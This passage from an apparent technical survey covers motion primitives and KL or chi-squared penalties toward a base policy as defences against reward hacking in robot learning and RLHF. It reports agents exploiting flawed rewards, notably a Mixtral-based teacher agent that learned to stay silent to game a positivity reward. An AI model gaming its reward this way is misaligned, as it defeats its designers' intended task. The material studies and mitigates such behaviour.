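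The convergence guarantee covers only the planned angle. A separate controller has to make the real joint follow the plan, so a robot can fall over even when every planned angle converges. The factor g − y₀ also removes the forcing from any movement that ends where it began. Walking needs a rhythmic DMP, which replaces the fading clock with a repeating phase. Dalal, Pathak and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives*, add that methods based on DMPs are sensitive to their settings and often do little more than clone demonstrations.

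### Rhythmic generators that the policy adjusts

Tan and colleagues added a learned correction to a rhythmic signal written by the designer, much as Bora's feed-forward adds one to a reference motion. When they left out the signal and let the policy move each leg by up to 0.5 radians, most training runs learned to gallop, and a few found gaits that are rare among animals. They wanted a trot, which they didn't know how to obtain through the reward. So they supplied one, at two steps a second:

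swing = 0.3 sin(4πt), extension = 2 + 0.35 sin(4πt).

One diagonal pair of legs followed these curves and the other pair ran half a cycle behind. With this signal alone, the real robot lost its balance at once and sat down on its rear legs. Training added a correction of up to 0.25 radians in either direction, and the robot then trotted.

| Gait on the real robot | Speed | Mechanical power |
|---|---|---|
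| Trot, tuned by experts | 0.56 m/s | 93 W |
| Trot, signal plus correction | 0.60 m/s | 72 W |
| Gallop, tuned by experts | 1.21 m/s | 290 W |
| Gallop, learned without a signal | 1.18 m/s | 189 W |

The learned gaits used 23% and 35% less power. The larger saving came from the gallop, which had no signal, so the savings were due to training with an energy penalty, not to the primitive. The signal determined the choice of gait.

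A fixed rhythm can't speed up when the operator asks for more speed. Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, let the policy adjust the generator as well as correct it. Each leg of their Minitaur follows

swing = C + A cos φ, extension = h + B sin φ,

leaving out a term for slopes. At every decision the policy chooses the frequency at which the phase φ advances, the stride size A and the walking height h, plus eight corrections for the legs.

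The policy also receives the phase, which acts as a memory. Iscen and colleagues show why this helps, using a task in which a point has to trace a distorted figure of eight. Where the path crosses itself, the correct next move depends on which part of the path the point is following, and a policy that receives only the position can't determine that. PPO failed on this task without the generator and came close to a perfect score with it. Giving PPO a clock instead also helped, but less.

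A simple linear policy was enough to control the simulated robot. It multiplied seven inputs (four measurements of tilt and rotation, the commanded speed and two numbers for the phase) by a table of 77 weights to get its 11 outputs. It learned to follow a changing speed command in fewer than 1,000 attempts of at most 25 seconds each, or less than seven hours of walking. That total excludes the work Iscen and colleagues had already done to optimise the walking generator on its own. Policies without a generator learned to walk but couldn't keep up with the changes in speed. Policies with the generator also worked on the real Minitaur, although its feet sometimes slipped at higher speeds.

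The corrections can undo the restriction. When Iscen and colleagues supplied a rough bounding rhythm, the policies trained with PPO largely overrode it and jumped in their own way. This is harmless if the rhythm was only meant to give training a quick start, but a designer who wants the bounding gait itself has to limit the corrections, as Tan and colleagues did. Even their limit is fairly loose, since a correction of 0.25 radians against the rhythm could shrink the swing from 0.3 radians to 0.05.

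### Putting a simulator exploit out of reach

A generator can also keep a policy away from motions that the simulator gets wrong. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a soft robotic fish whose single motor bends a flexible tail. Their simulator calculates the force of the water from the tail's speed at that instant and ignores the wake. If A is the size of the stroke and f its frequency, then

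tail speed = 2πfA, and thrust is proportional to (tail speed)².

In simulation, a 30° stroke at 1.3 beats a second produces the same thrust as a 3° flutter at 13 beats a second. Real fish swim with large strokes and gain thrust from the swirling water they leave behind. When a policy commanded the motor directly, it settled on the flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy made the strokes smaller and more frequent to reach the same tail speed.

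Maloney and colleagues then had the policy set the parameters of a repeating signal:

motor angle = θ_c + a₁ cos φ + b₁ sin φ + a₂ cos 2φ + b₂ sin 2φ.

They capped its frequency at 4 Hz, the top of the range in which they had fitted the water forces to measurements of the real fish. In simulation, 97% of the power in the tail's velocity then lay below 4 Hz, compared with 44% under direct control. The last two terms run at twice the chosen frequency, so they can still exceed 4 Hz, but the real fish beat its tail only 1.3 times a second.

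Without further training, the fish swam in an outdoor pool and came within 20 cm of 13 of 22 fixed targets. It also came that close in seven of eight trials in which the researchers disturbed it. They attribute the transfer to the frequency cap. This explanation is plausible, but they never tested the direct policy on the real fish, and they trained the simulated policies with different models of the water and the motor.

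### Skills with adjustable settings

For robot arms, designers often write complete skills and let the policy choose among them. Dalal and colleagues wrote a library that includes lifting, pushing and grasping from above. Each skill has a few settings, which for the grasp are a horizontal position (two numbers), how far to move down and how far to close the gripper.

At each decision, the policy takes a camera image and outputs a probability and settings for every skill. With ten skills and three settings each, it outputs 40 numbers. The program samples one skill according to the probabilities, computes the target position s* from that skill's settings, and runs an ordinary feedback loop for 100 to 300 small steps to move the arm from its current position s to s*. For a 20 cm lift, s* is 20 cm above the current position. The policy then receives a new image and any reward earned during those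 steps.

Motion primitives make random exploration more likely to succeed. An arm making small random movements hardly ever picks anything up. If a task needs three particular skills in order and the library has ten, an agent choosing skills at random will get the sequence right once in 1,000 tries on average, and less often if it must also choose the right settings for each skill. Such successes are rare, but training runs include more than enough tries to find them.

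Dalal and colleagues tested this on six kitchen tasks, rewarding the agent only for success. The table gives their average results for three learning algorithms, with 15 trials per task.

| Algorithm | Moving the hand directly | Choosing skills |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26% | 94% |
| SAC, which reuses old data | 42% | 91% |
| Dreamer, which learns a model of the world | 71% | 96% |

Algorithms that did worse with direct control gained more from the skills, which fits the idea that the skills make up for poor exploration. All three algorithms always opened the hinged cabinet with the skills and never with direct control. On Metaworld, a set of 50 manipulation tasks, Dreamer succeeded at 43 with the skills and 21 without.

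An agent restricted to skills responds slowly, because each skill runs to the end once it starts, even if the object slips. Dalal and colleagues included a skill that moves the hand by any chosen amount, but it too holds one target until it finishes, so drawing a smooth circle would take a great many decisions. They also expect that writing skills for complicated bodies would take a lot of expert knowledge. Both problems apply to a walking robot, which can't pause mid-stride to wait for the next decision.

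### Compressing thousands of recordings into one module

Designers can extract the primitives for bodies like these from motion capture. In *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control*, Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues (2018) did this for a simulated humanoid in four stages.

1. They cut a public motion library into snippets of two to six seconds and trained a separate tracking policy for each, 2,707 in all.
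2. They ran each of these experts 100 times with random noise in its actions, and recorded the action that the expert intended in each state instead of the noisy one that the body carried out. The data therefore show how to recover from small errors.
3. They trained two networks together on all the recordings. An encoder looks at the current state and the next five states of the expert's movement, written x_t, and compresses them into a code z_t of 60 numbers. A decoder receives the code and the body's current state s_t and has to reproduce the expert's action a_t.
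4. They discarded the encoder and trained a new high-level policy for each task. It outputs a code at every step, and the decoder, which no longer changes, turns the code into joint commands.

The third stage maximises

E[ Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t, z_t) + β( log p(z_t | z_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | z_{t−1}, x_t) ) ].

The first term rewards accurate copying by the decoder π. The second keeps the encoder q close to a simple random process p, in which each code is mostly a repeat of the last:

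z_t = 0.95 z_{t−1} + 0.31 ε,

with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. The factor 0.31 is √(1 − 0.95²), which keeps the overall spread of the codes at 1. This process makes neighbouring moments of a movement have similar codes. It also limits how much detail about the future the code can carry, so similar movements have to share codes. Merel and colleagues got the best copying with β = 0.1, and copying got worse when they replaced the 0.95 with zero.

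With the finished decoder, high-level policies learned to run to targets that kept moving, follow changing speed commands and jump across gaps using a simulated camera. The target task rewarded only success. DeepMind later used the same kind of module for simulated humanoid football. Merel and colleagues describe the movements as rather humanlike, but they provide only videos as evidence and did not measure the likeness.

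### Learning codes without copying experts

Peng, whose earlier methods track clips or reward their style, also worked on a version that needs no experts to copy. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ASE* (adversarial skill embeddings), train the low-level policy directly by reinforcement learning, with a random code as an extra input. The objective is

maximise −D_JS( d^π(s, s′) ‖ d^M(s, s′) ) + β I(s, s′; z).

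The first term measures how far the agent's movements, taken as pairs of consecutive states, differ overall from those in the recordings. A discriminator estimates it, as in AMP. With this term alone, the agent could ignore the code and always walk the same way. The second term, the mutual information, prevents this by measuring how well the code can be identified from the movement. If eight equally likely codes produced eight recognisable gaits, the mutual information would be three bits, and if all eight produced the same walk, it would be zero.

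Peng and colleagues argue that tracking can keep a module too close to its recordings, while their objective lets it learn new movements in the same general style. They trained the module on more than a hundred clips, using the equivalent of ten years of simulated experience. Some of the training started from random poses, including fallen ones, so the module learned to get up. High-level policies could then use that ability without learning it again.

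PULSE, which Zhengyi Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, returns to copying recorded motion. It compresses a single policy that has already learned to track a very large motion library, and learns which codes are likely in each state of the body. This is more informative than Merel's random process, which ignores the state, because a code for tucking the legs makes sense in mid-air but not halfway through a step. ASE's style objective may fail to reproduce some of the recordings, while PULSE covers whatever the original tracker could do but is less likely to go beyond it.

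### Movements outside the repertoire

Restricting an agent can rule out movements it needs, as happened with the robotic fish. The signal generator could not turn the fish tightly enough in that pool to reach any of the four targets that lay to the side and slightly behind it. For the same reason, the fish traced the loops cleanly only once in ten attempts to follow a target round a figure of eight. It did reach targets almost directly behind it by making a wide U-turn.

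The limits of learned primitives are harder to see, because a failure may lie in the decoder or in the codes it receives. To separate the two, Merel and colleagues took new clips that the module had failed to imitate and searched directly for codes that would make the decoder reproduce the expert's actions. Among clips on which the module had scored less than half as well as the expert, the typical score rose from 43% of the expert's to 78%. So the decoder could already perform much of what was missing, including some jumping and backward walking, but the encoder had chosen the wrong codes. Correcting the remaining failures probably requires more recordings of these rarer movements.

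A common remedy is to add a small correction δ to the primitive's output, as Tan and colleagues did. Limiting the correction's size to |δ| ≤ d does not limit how quickly it changes. A policy that makes 50 decisions a second can reverse δ at every decision, producing 25 full cycles a second. Even if d is 0.1 radians, a smooth oscillation of that amplitude and frequency would have a peak speed of 2π × 25 × 0.1 ≈ 16 radians per second. Motors wouldn't follow it fully, but the joint would shake. The correction therefore needs a limit on its size and either a limit on its rate of change or a smoothness penalty.

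### Codes that never occurred in training

A high-level policy can produce bad movement even with a good decoder if it sends the decoder unfamiliar codes. The decoder outputs an action for any 60 numbers, but it has learned sensible actions only for codes like those it received in its own training. If an unfamiliar code happens to earn more reward, the high-level policy's training will favour it, and the jerky motion that the primitives were supposed to prevent can return.

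A code can easily fall outside the familiar region even when none of its numbers is unusual by itself. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, a typical code of 60 numbers lies about √60 ≈ 7.7 from the origin, and almost all lie between 5 and 10. A single number is at least 2 from zero about 5% of the time, so a value of 2 is not rare. But a code in which every number is 2 lies 15.5 from the origin, which would practically never occur in training.

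The evidence from Merel and colleagues fits this account, though they did not test it directly. With a very weak pull towards the random process (β = 0.001), the humanoid was more likely to fall when they first connected an untrained high-level policy. It also learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. A weak pull lets the encoder scatter its codes, leaving untrained gaps between them, and a new policy that chooses codes at random will often pick one from a gap.

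One remedy is to bound the codes. Limiting each number separately does little, because limits of ±2 still allow the code in the example. ASE keeps all its codes on the surface of a sphere, rescaling the high-level policy's outputs to lie on it. It also draws codes from the whole sphere during training, so the low-level policy is trained on every region, whereas Merel's decoder was trained only on the codes that the encoder produced.

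Another reply uses the distribution of codes itself. In PULSE, the high-level policy outputs an offset from the code that is most likely in the body's current state, so an output of zero already gives a typical movement. A designer can also subtract a penalty for improbable codes. For Merel's random process, the negative log-probability of a code is, apart from a constant,

‖z_t − 0.95 z_{t−1}‖² / 0.195,

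which penalises sudden changes of code as well as extreme ones.

### Switching between primitives

Two motion primitives that each work well alone can still work badly in sequence. Suppose one ends with a knee target of 0.2 radians and the next begins at 0.8. With a stiffness of 50 Nm per radian, the controller's torque jumps by 30 Nm at the switch. Iscen and colleagues warn that abrupt switches between separately trained controllers can cause jerky motion and loss of balance. This is one reason they trained a single policy with an adjustable generator.

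Smoothing the change helps. The fish's generator moves each parameter gradually towards the value that the policy has requested:

du/dt = (u* − u) / 0.1 s.

It covers 63% of the distance in a tenth of a second and 95% in three tenths, which lets the stroke adapt within one beat without jumping. A DMP provides similar protection. If its goal changes during a movement, the planned angle and speed continue from their current values, and only the acceleration jumps. Merel and colleagues report that playing one sequence of learned codes after another gave seamless transitions only in certain cases, such as making several turns in a row.

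A humanoid can fall even when its joint targets change smoothly. To go from running to standing, for example, it first has to lose its forward speed. The high-level policy therefore needs to practise transitions that start at awkward moments as well as convenient ones.

### Natural movement towards the wrong goal

Motion primitives constrain how an agent moves, but they don't correct a wrong task reward. Given the reward that made the bicycle ride in circles in 1998, a humanoid with a decoder trained on human walking could walk in circles with a natural gait. It might learn to do so sooner than an agent without primitives, because it wouldn't have to discover walking first. The fault would also be harder to spot on video, because the movement would look normal.

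Restricting an agent to motion primitives removes an exploit only if the exploit depends on a movement outside the set of primitives. The fish's flutter depended on such a movement, and so would a walking robot's exploit of vibrating its feet to gain speed from errors in the simulated physics. The agent may still circle, stop early or stand still to collect an alive bonus, because these exploits need no unusual movement.

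Before training, an engineer can try to produce the intended behaviour with the primitives, using hand-picked skills, generator settings or codes found by direct search. The repertoire is too small if no choice of primitives can produce the behaviour. If one does, the engineer can use the return from that run to check for reward exploits.

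## How strongly to hold an agent to its prior

Motion primitives make some movements impossible. A penalty for departing from a base policy leaves every movement available but discourages unfamiliar ones, and the designer has to choose how strong to make it. If the penalty is too weak, the agent still gains from exploits, and if it is too strong, the agent can't improve on the expert.

### The objective and its solution

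Let π₀ be the base policy, for instance the controller already in use or a network cloned from demonstrations. The usual objective is

maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from π₀. For each action that π takes, one calculates how many times more likely π was to take it than π₀, takes the logarithm, and averages the results:

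KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if π sometimes takes an action that π₀ never takes. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat.

For a single decision, the best policy has a simple form:

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z, and put this into the objective. It becomes

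β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses this result to treat π₀ as a prior belief about good behaviour and the reward as evidence that updates it. In a task with many decisions, the action's advantage replaces r(a), as *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) explains.

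Suppose a robot's base policy walks with probability 0.9, hops with probability 0.099 and uses an exploit with probability 0.001. The rewards are 1, 1.2 and 3 respectively, but the exploit is really worth nothing.

| β | Walking | Hopping | Exploit | Average reward as written | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.02 | 1.019 |
| 1 | 87.5% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 1.04 | 1.016 |
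| 0.5 | 81.6% | 13.4% | 5.0% | 1.13 | 0.977 |
| 0.25 | 21.9% | 5.4% | 72.7% | 2.46 | 0.284 |

The change is abrupt because the reward is inside an exponential. The exploit becomes more common than walking once β falls below about 0.29. Hopping, the legitimate improvement, never exceeds 14% at any β because the exploit becomes dominant first. A weak prior is useful only when the reward is sound. If the designer corrects the exploit's reward to 1, a β of 0.05 produces 86% hopping.

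For a walking robot, the policy usually outputs a normal distribution over each joint's target angle. If the agent's and the prior's distributions both have standard deviation σ and their means differ by Δ, the divergence for that joint is Δ²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.2 radians, a difference of 0.1 radians in each of 12 joints adds up to 1.5 nats per decision, or 75 nats per second at 50 decisions per second. The penalty therefore acts like a squared distance between joint targets, and halving σ for both policies makes it four times as large for the same β and Δ.

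### Comparing the states that policies reach

*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as getting a lower true reward than the base policy. The example already meets this definition at β = 1, though only just. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if it has some correlation ρ above zero with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy can be very wrong elsewhere, and an agent trained on it may reach those other states and actions.

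From this they prove a guarantee. Let G be the gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, and T the gain in average true reward. Each is in units of the standard deviation that the reward has under the base policy. Then

T ≥ (1/ρ) [ G − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ].

The chi-squared divergence χ² compares how often the trained policy and the base policy take each action in each state. If μ(s, a) is the share of discounted time that the trained policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ₀(s, a) is the base policy's share, then χ² is the average of μ/μ₀ − 1, weighted by μ.

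The proof starts with the standardised proxy reward minus ρ times the standardised true reward. Under the base policy, this difference has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to other states can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So G can exceed ρT by at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²), and rearranging gives the guarantee.

With ρ = 0.8 and G = 0.9, a policy with χ² = 1 improves the true reward by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.375, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. This bound is a reason to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy.

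Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by the states they visit because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. In one of their constructions, the base policy leaves a good state with a probability of 1% per step when the discount is 0.99. A policy that leaves with a probability of 2% differs by only 0.004 nats per decision in that state, but spends a third less discounted time there. They prove that almost all penalties based only on actions cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward.

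They prefer chi-squared divergence to KL divergence because chi-squared rises much faster for behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. In the walking example, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises KL from 0.01 to 4.4 and chi-squared from 0.04 to 527.

Nobody can calculate the visit shares of a neural network policy directly, so the researchers train a discriminator, much like AMP's, to tell the two policies' experience apart. Its output estimates ln(μ/μ₀), and the program subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from each reward before the PPO update.

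They tested the method on the traffic, COVID and insulin tasks from Pan and colleagues, and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy in the grid world also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The last task was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. There, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

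| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
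| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |

Every agent without a penalty performed far worse than the base policy. Penalising actions prevented this but did not meaningfully improve on the base policy in the COVID and insulin tasks. Penalising both states and actions improved on the base policy in all four tasks where the two kinds of penalty differ. They don't differ for the language model because it gives one response to a prompt, so its actions don't lead to new states.

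Staying close to the base policy can also limit improvement. The best chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only 11% in the COVID task. The bound is likewise weak when the agent can improve only by visiting states that the base policy never reaches. In that case, the method can prevent a loss but can't guarantee a gain.

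These scores are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's result at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. An engineer who could measure the true reward well enough to choose the weight this way would have little need for a proxy. However, the chi-squared and state-based penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which matters more in practice than the best score. None of the tasks involved a legged robot.

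Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their objective is

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − G²).

Subtracting G² accounts for the fact that any policy that raises the proxy reward must depart from the base policy. In the example with ρ = 0.8, G = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.375 to 0.46. The revised method reportedly achieves better worst-case returns than the original in five environments, as its objective intends, and also better average returns across a range of correlations. Both methods still need a value for ρ. For a robot, a designer could estimate it by having people rate short clips of the existing controller and comparing the ratings with the rewards.

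### When the base policy is only an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the base policy is often a learned imitation of a trusted expert. A policy can be close to the imitator and still do things the expert never would.

Suppose the expert never uses an exploit, but the imitator uses it with a probability of 0.1%. The imitator still matches the expert well, with a KL(expert ‖ imitator) of only 0.001. If the trained policy copies the imitator exactly, its penalty is zero, but KL(policy ‖ expert) is infinite because the policy sometimes uses an exploit that the expert never uses. Training an imitator to make KL(expert ‖ imitator) small therefore doesn't limit KL(policy ‖ expert).

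The gap matters most in new situations. An ideal imitator considers every explanation of the expert's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. For any explanation that fits the recordings, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that hasn't happened yet, and then predicts that the expert will maximise the reward. If describing the event and the reward takes 20 extra bits, the second explanation gets at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the weight of the first. The recordings don't change this ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour so far. After the event, a policy can therefore switch to maximising the reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 14 nats. More recordings help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

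One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral served as both the base policy and the student, and each conversation had a total KL budget. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of the budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so further silence incurred almost no KL penalty. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to this agent 89% of the time, and to an agent with 10 nats 85% of the time.

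A budget of 10 nats lets the agent settle on any behaviour that the base policy shows in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the agent had moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, as they acknowledge, because Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earns.

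Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps several plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an exploit probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and no policy with a finite penalty can use it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models is correct, a policy is always at least as close to the expert as it is to the imitator. Nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator exactly. A small group of cloned networks might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a failure could be catastrophic.

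For a legged robot, the designer can often avoid the imitation gap more easily. If the trusted expert is a program, the program itself can serve as the base policy, with a little noise added. A cloned network is riskier after a stumble or on unfamiliar ground. It may give reasonable probability to almost any action, which allows exploits, or it may be confidently wrong, in which case the penalty holds the robot to a bad action.

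### When rare errors in the reward are enormous

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to a reward made up of the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed under the base policy, meaning that its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as errors grow, a policy can raise its average reward without limit while its KL divergence from the base policy shrinks towards zero.

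It does so by seeking out a huge error very rarely. Suppose the policy reaches errors above t with probability 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to its average reward. The table compares the KL divergence this requires for two kinds of error. Under the base policy, a heavy-tailed error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a light-tailed one with probability e⁻ᵗ.

| t | Policy's probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
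|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, a larger error incurs a smaller KL penalty because the policy needs it less often. No value of β reliably prevents the policy from exploiting such errors, and applying the KL penalty to visited states instead of actions doesn't help. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

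Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best result 1% of the time would have moved the language model 13 nats from its prior and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, other researchers have seen true quality fall as training on such reward models continues. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to errors that depend on the true value.

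A chi-squared penalty overcomes much of this objection. The inequality behind Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee limits the rise in average reward to the reward's standard deviation times √χ², as long as that standard deviation is finite. In the heavy-tailed example, √χ² is about 316 when t is 1,000 and about 3,200 when t is 100,000, so the penalty is now larger for the rarer error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar limit for Rényi divergences, a family of penalties closely related to chi-squared, under certain kinds of heavy tail.

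Capping the reward also works. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort a task with real extremes, such as trading shares, but walking at a commanded speed has no such extremes. A robot rewarded in proportion to its speed could earn a very large reward from a rare physics error that launches it across the floor. ANYmal's speed-tracking term never exceeds 1, and the same launch earns almost nothing under it.

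Another approach is to train on a deliberately pessimistic reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained this way did better without a KL penalty than with one, even though it moved far from its base policy. Like the corrected exploit in the walking example, this suggests that a better reward allows a weaker prior.

### Choosing the weight

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a suitable proxy can improve on existing performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even when unlimited optimisation of an imperfect proxy would be disastrous. The proof doesn't give the right limit for a particular robot, so the designer has to find it by experiment.

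Suppose an exploit has probability p under the base policy and earns d more than normal behaviour. As a rough starting point, β must be at least d/ln(q/p) to keep the exploit's probability below about q. With d = 2, p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, that is about 0.87. In a task with many decisions, d and p refer to whole episodes. The designer rarely knows p, so it is safer to train at several values of β, each about a third of the one before. The sweep should run from a value where the agent barely differs from the base policy to one where the penalty has almost no effect. For a chi-squared penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues tried weights from one standard deviation of the proxy reward down to a hundredth of that. With a style reward, the designer varies the style weight instead.

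The most useful plot has departure from the prior on the horizontal axis, because the same β can mean different things for different rewards and action noise. The vertical axis should show three things:

- the reward as written
- task success, measured separately from the reward
- the quality of the movement, such as symmetry, peak joint error or people's preferences between clips

In the walking example, the reward as written rises with each row of the table while the true reward falls. On a plot of real results, the useful range ends where the two curves separate. The designer should choose a noticeably stronger prior than the one at that point, because the change can be sudden, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic task. It also helps to train several times at each weight, since a single run may miss the exploit.

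Departure from the prior should be measured as a total over the whole episode. When Cohen and colleagues spread the same total over a longer conversation, the average per word fell, but empty replies stayed about as frequent or became more so. With a fixed β, the agent ignored the penalty once it found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to stop this kept it from learning. They therefore set a hard limit on the total and raised it gradually. A limit for a language model is no guide to the right limit for a robot, which might use 75 nats in a second through small changes in its joint targets.

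### Weakening the prior during training

A strong prior helps most early on, when the agent knows little, and may hold it back later. DAPG weakens its demonstration term on a fixed schedule, while Predictive Style Matching delays its style terms until the robot can balance. Neither schedule depends on whether the movement improves or worsens as the weights of these terms change.

A more cautious procedure is to weaken the prior only while an independent measure of behaviour keeps improving:

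1. Save the policy and measure its behaviour with random exploration switched off.
2. Lower β or the style weight by a modest amount, perhaps 20%, and continue training.
3. Measure the behaviour again on the same commands and terrain.
4. Keep the new weight if the measure has improved by more than its usual variation between tests. Otherwise restore the saved policy and the old weight, and stop lowering it.

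Restoring only the weight may not be enough, because a policy that has found an exploit can be slow to abandon it.

The measure must also be able to detect a failure. When Bora trained the simulated humanoid to lift one leg, the program enlarged the reference motion whenever the average joint error stayed below 0.25 radians. It enlarged the motion at all seven checks, even though the robot never lifted the leg and its hip missed the target by 59°, or about 1 radian. The recorded error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians because the program averaged it over ten joints and the whole motion.

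Bora recommends using the largest error in any joint that should move, together with a direct test of the outcome, such as whether the lifted foot carries less than 1 N. The program should also record how often a check blocks advancement, since a check that never does gives no information. Exploration should be switched off during these checks. During training, Bora's measure of foot height reached 61 to 69% of its target only because random ankle movements were tipping the foot onto its toe.

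Even a good measure becomes less independent if the designer uses it to decide every change to the prior's weight, because tuning then keeps whichever policies happen to score well on it. The designer should therefore keep one measure out of tuning, such as people's ratings of new clips, and use it only on the finished policy.

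## Choosing among the remedies and combining them

Several remedies can correct the same fault. For example, a torque penalty, a few seconds of recorded animal motion or a slow rhythmic generator might each stop a robot from vibrating its feet. They differ in how much tuning and data they need and how much they restrict the robot's movement. Few experiments compare them on the same robot and task. The best direct comparison concerns a robot dog, and most of the evidence about combining remedies comes from football.

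### Thirteen hand-written terms or 4.5 seconds of dog motion

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a simulated A1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, to follow speed and turning commands. They compared three rewards:

- a plain reward for following the commands
- a hand-written reward with 13 further terms from Rudin and colleagues' work, such as penalties on torque, joint acceleration, collisions and abrupt actions
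- an AMP style reward, with a weight of 0.65, plus the plain reward with a weight of 0.35

The discriminator learned the style from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. Inverse kinematics adapted the recorded motion to the robot's body. Training took 16 hours on one GPU.

Escontrela and colleagues measured energy use as the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. A value of 1 means that moving the robot one metre takes as much energy as lifting it one metre.

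| Commanded speed | Speed: plain | Speed: hand-written | Speed: style | Cost: plain | Cost: hand-written | Cost: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The robot with the plain reward followed the speed commands most accurately, so a designer looking only at task performance would have chosen it. But it moved by vibrating its legs and hammering its feet on the ground, which Escontrela and colleagues attribute to inaccurate contact physics. Its power use (energy per unit distance multiplied by speed) rose by only about 40% while its speed nearly quadrupled, so most of the energy probably went into the vibration at every speed.

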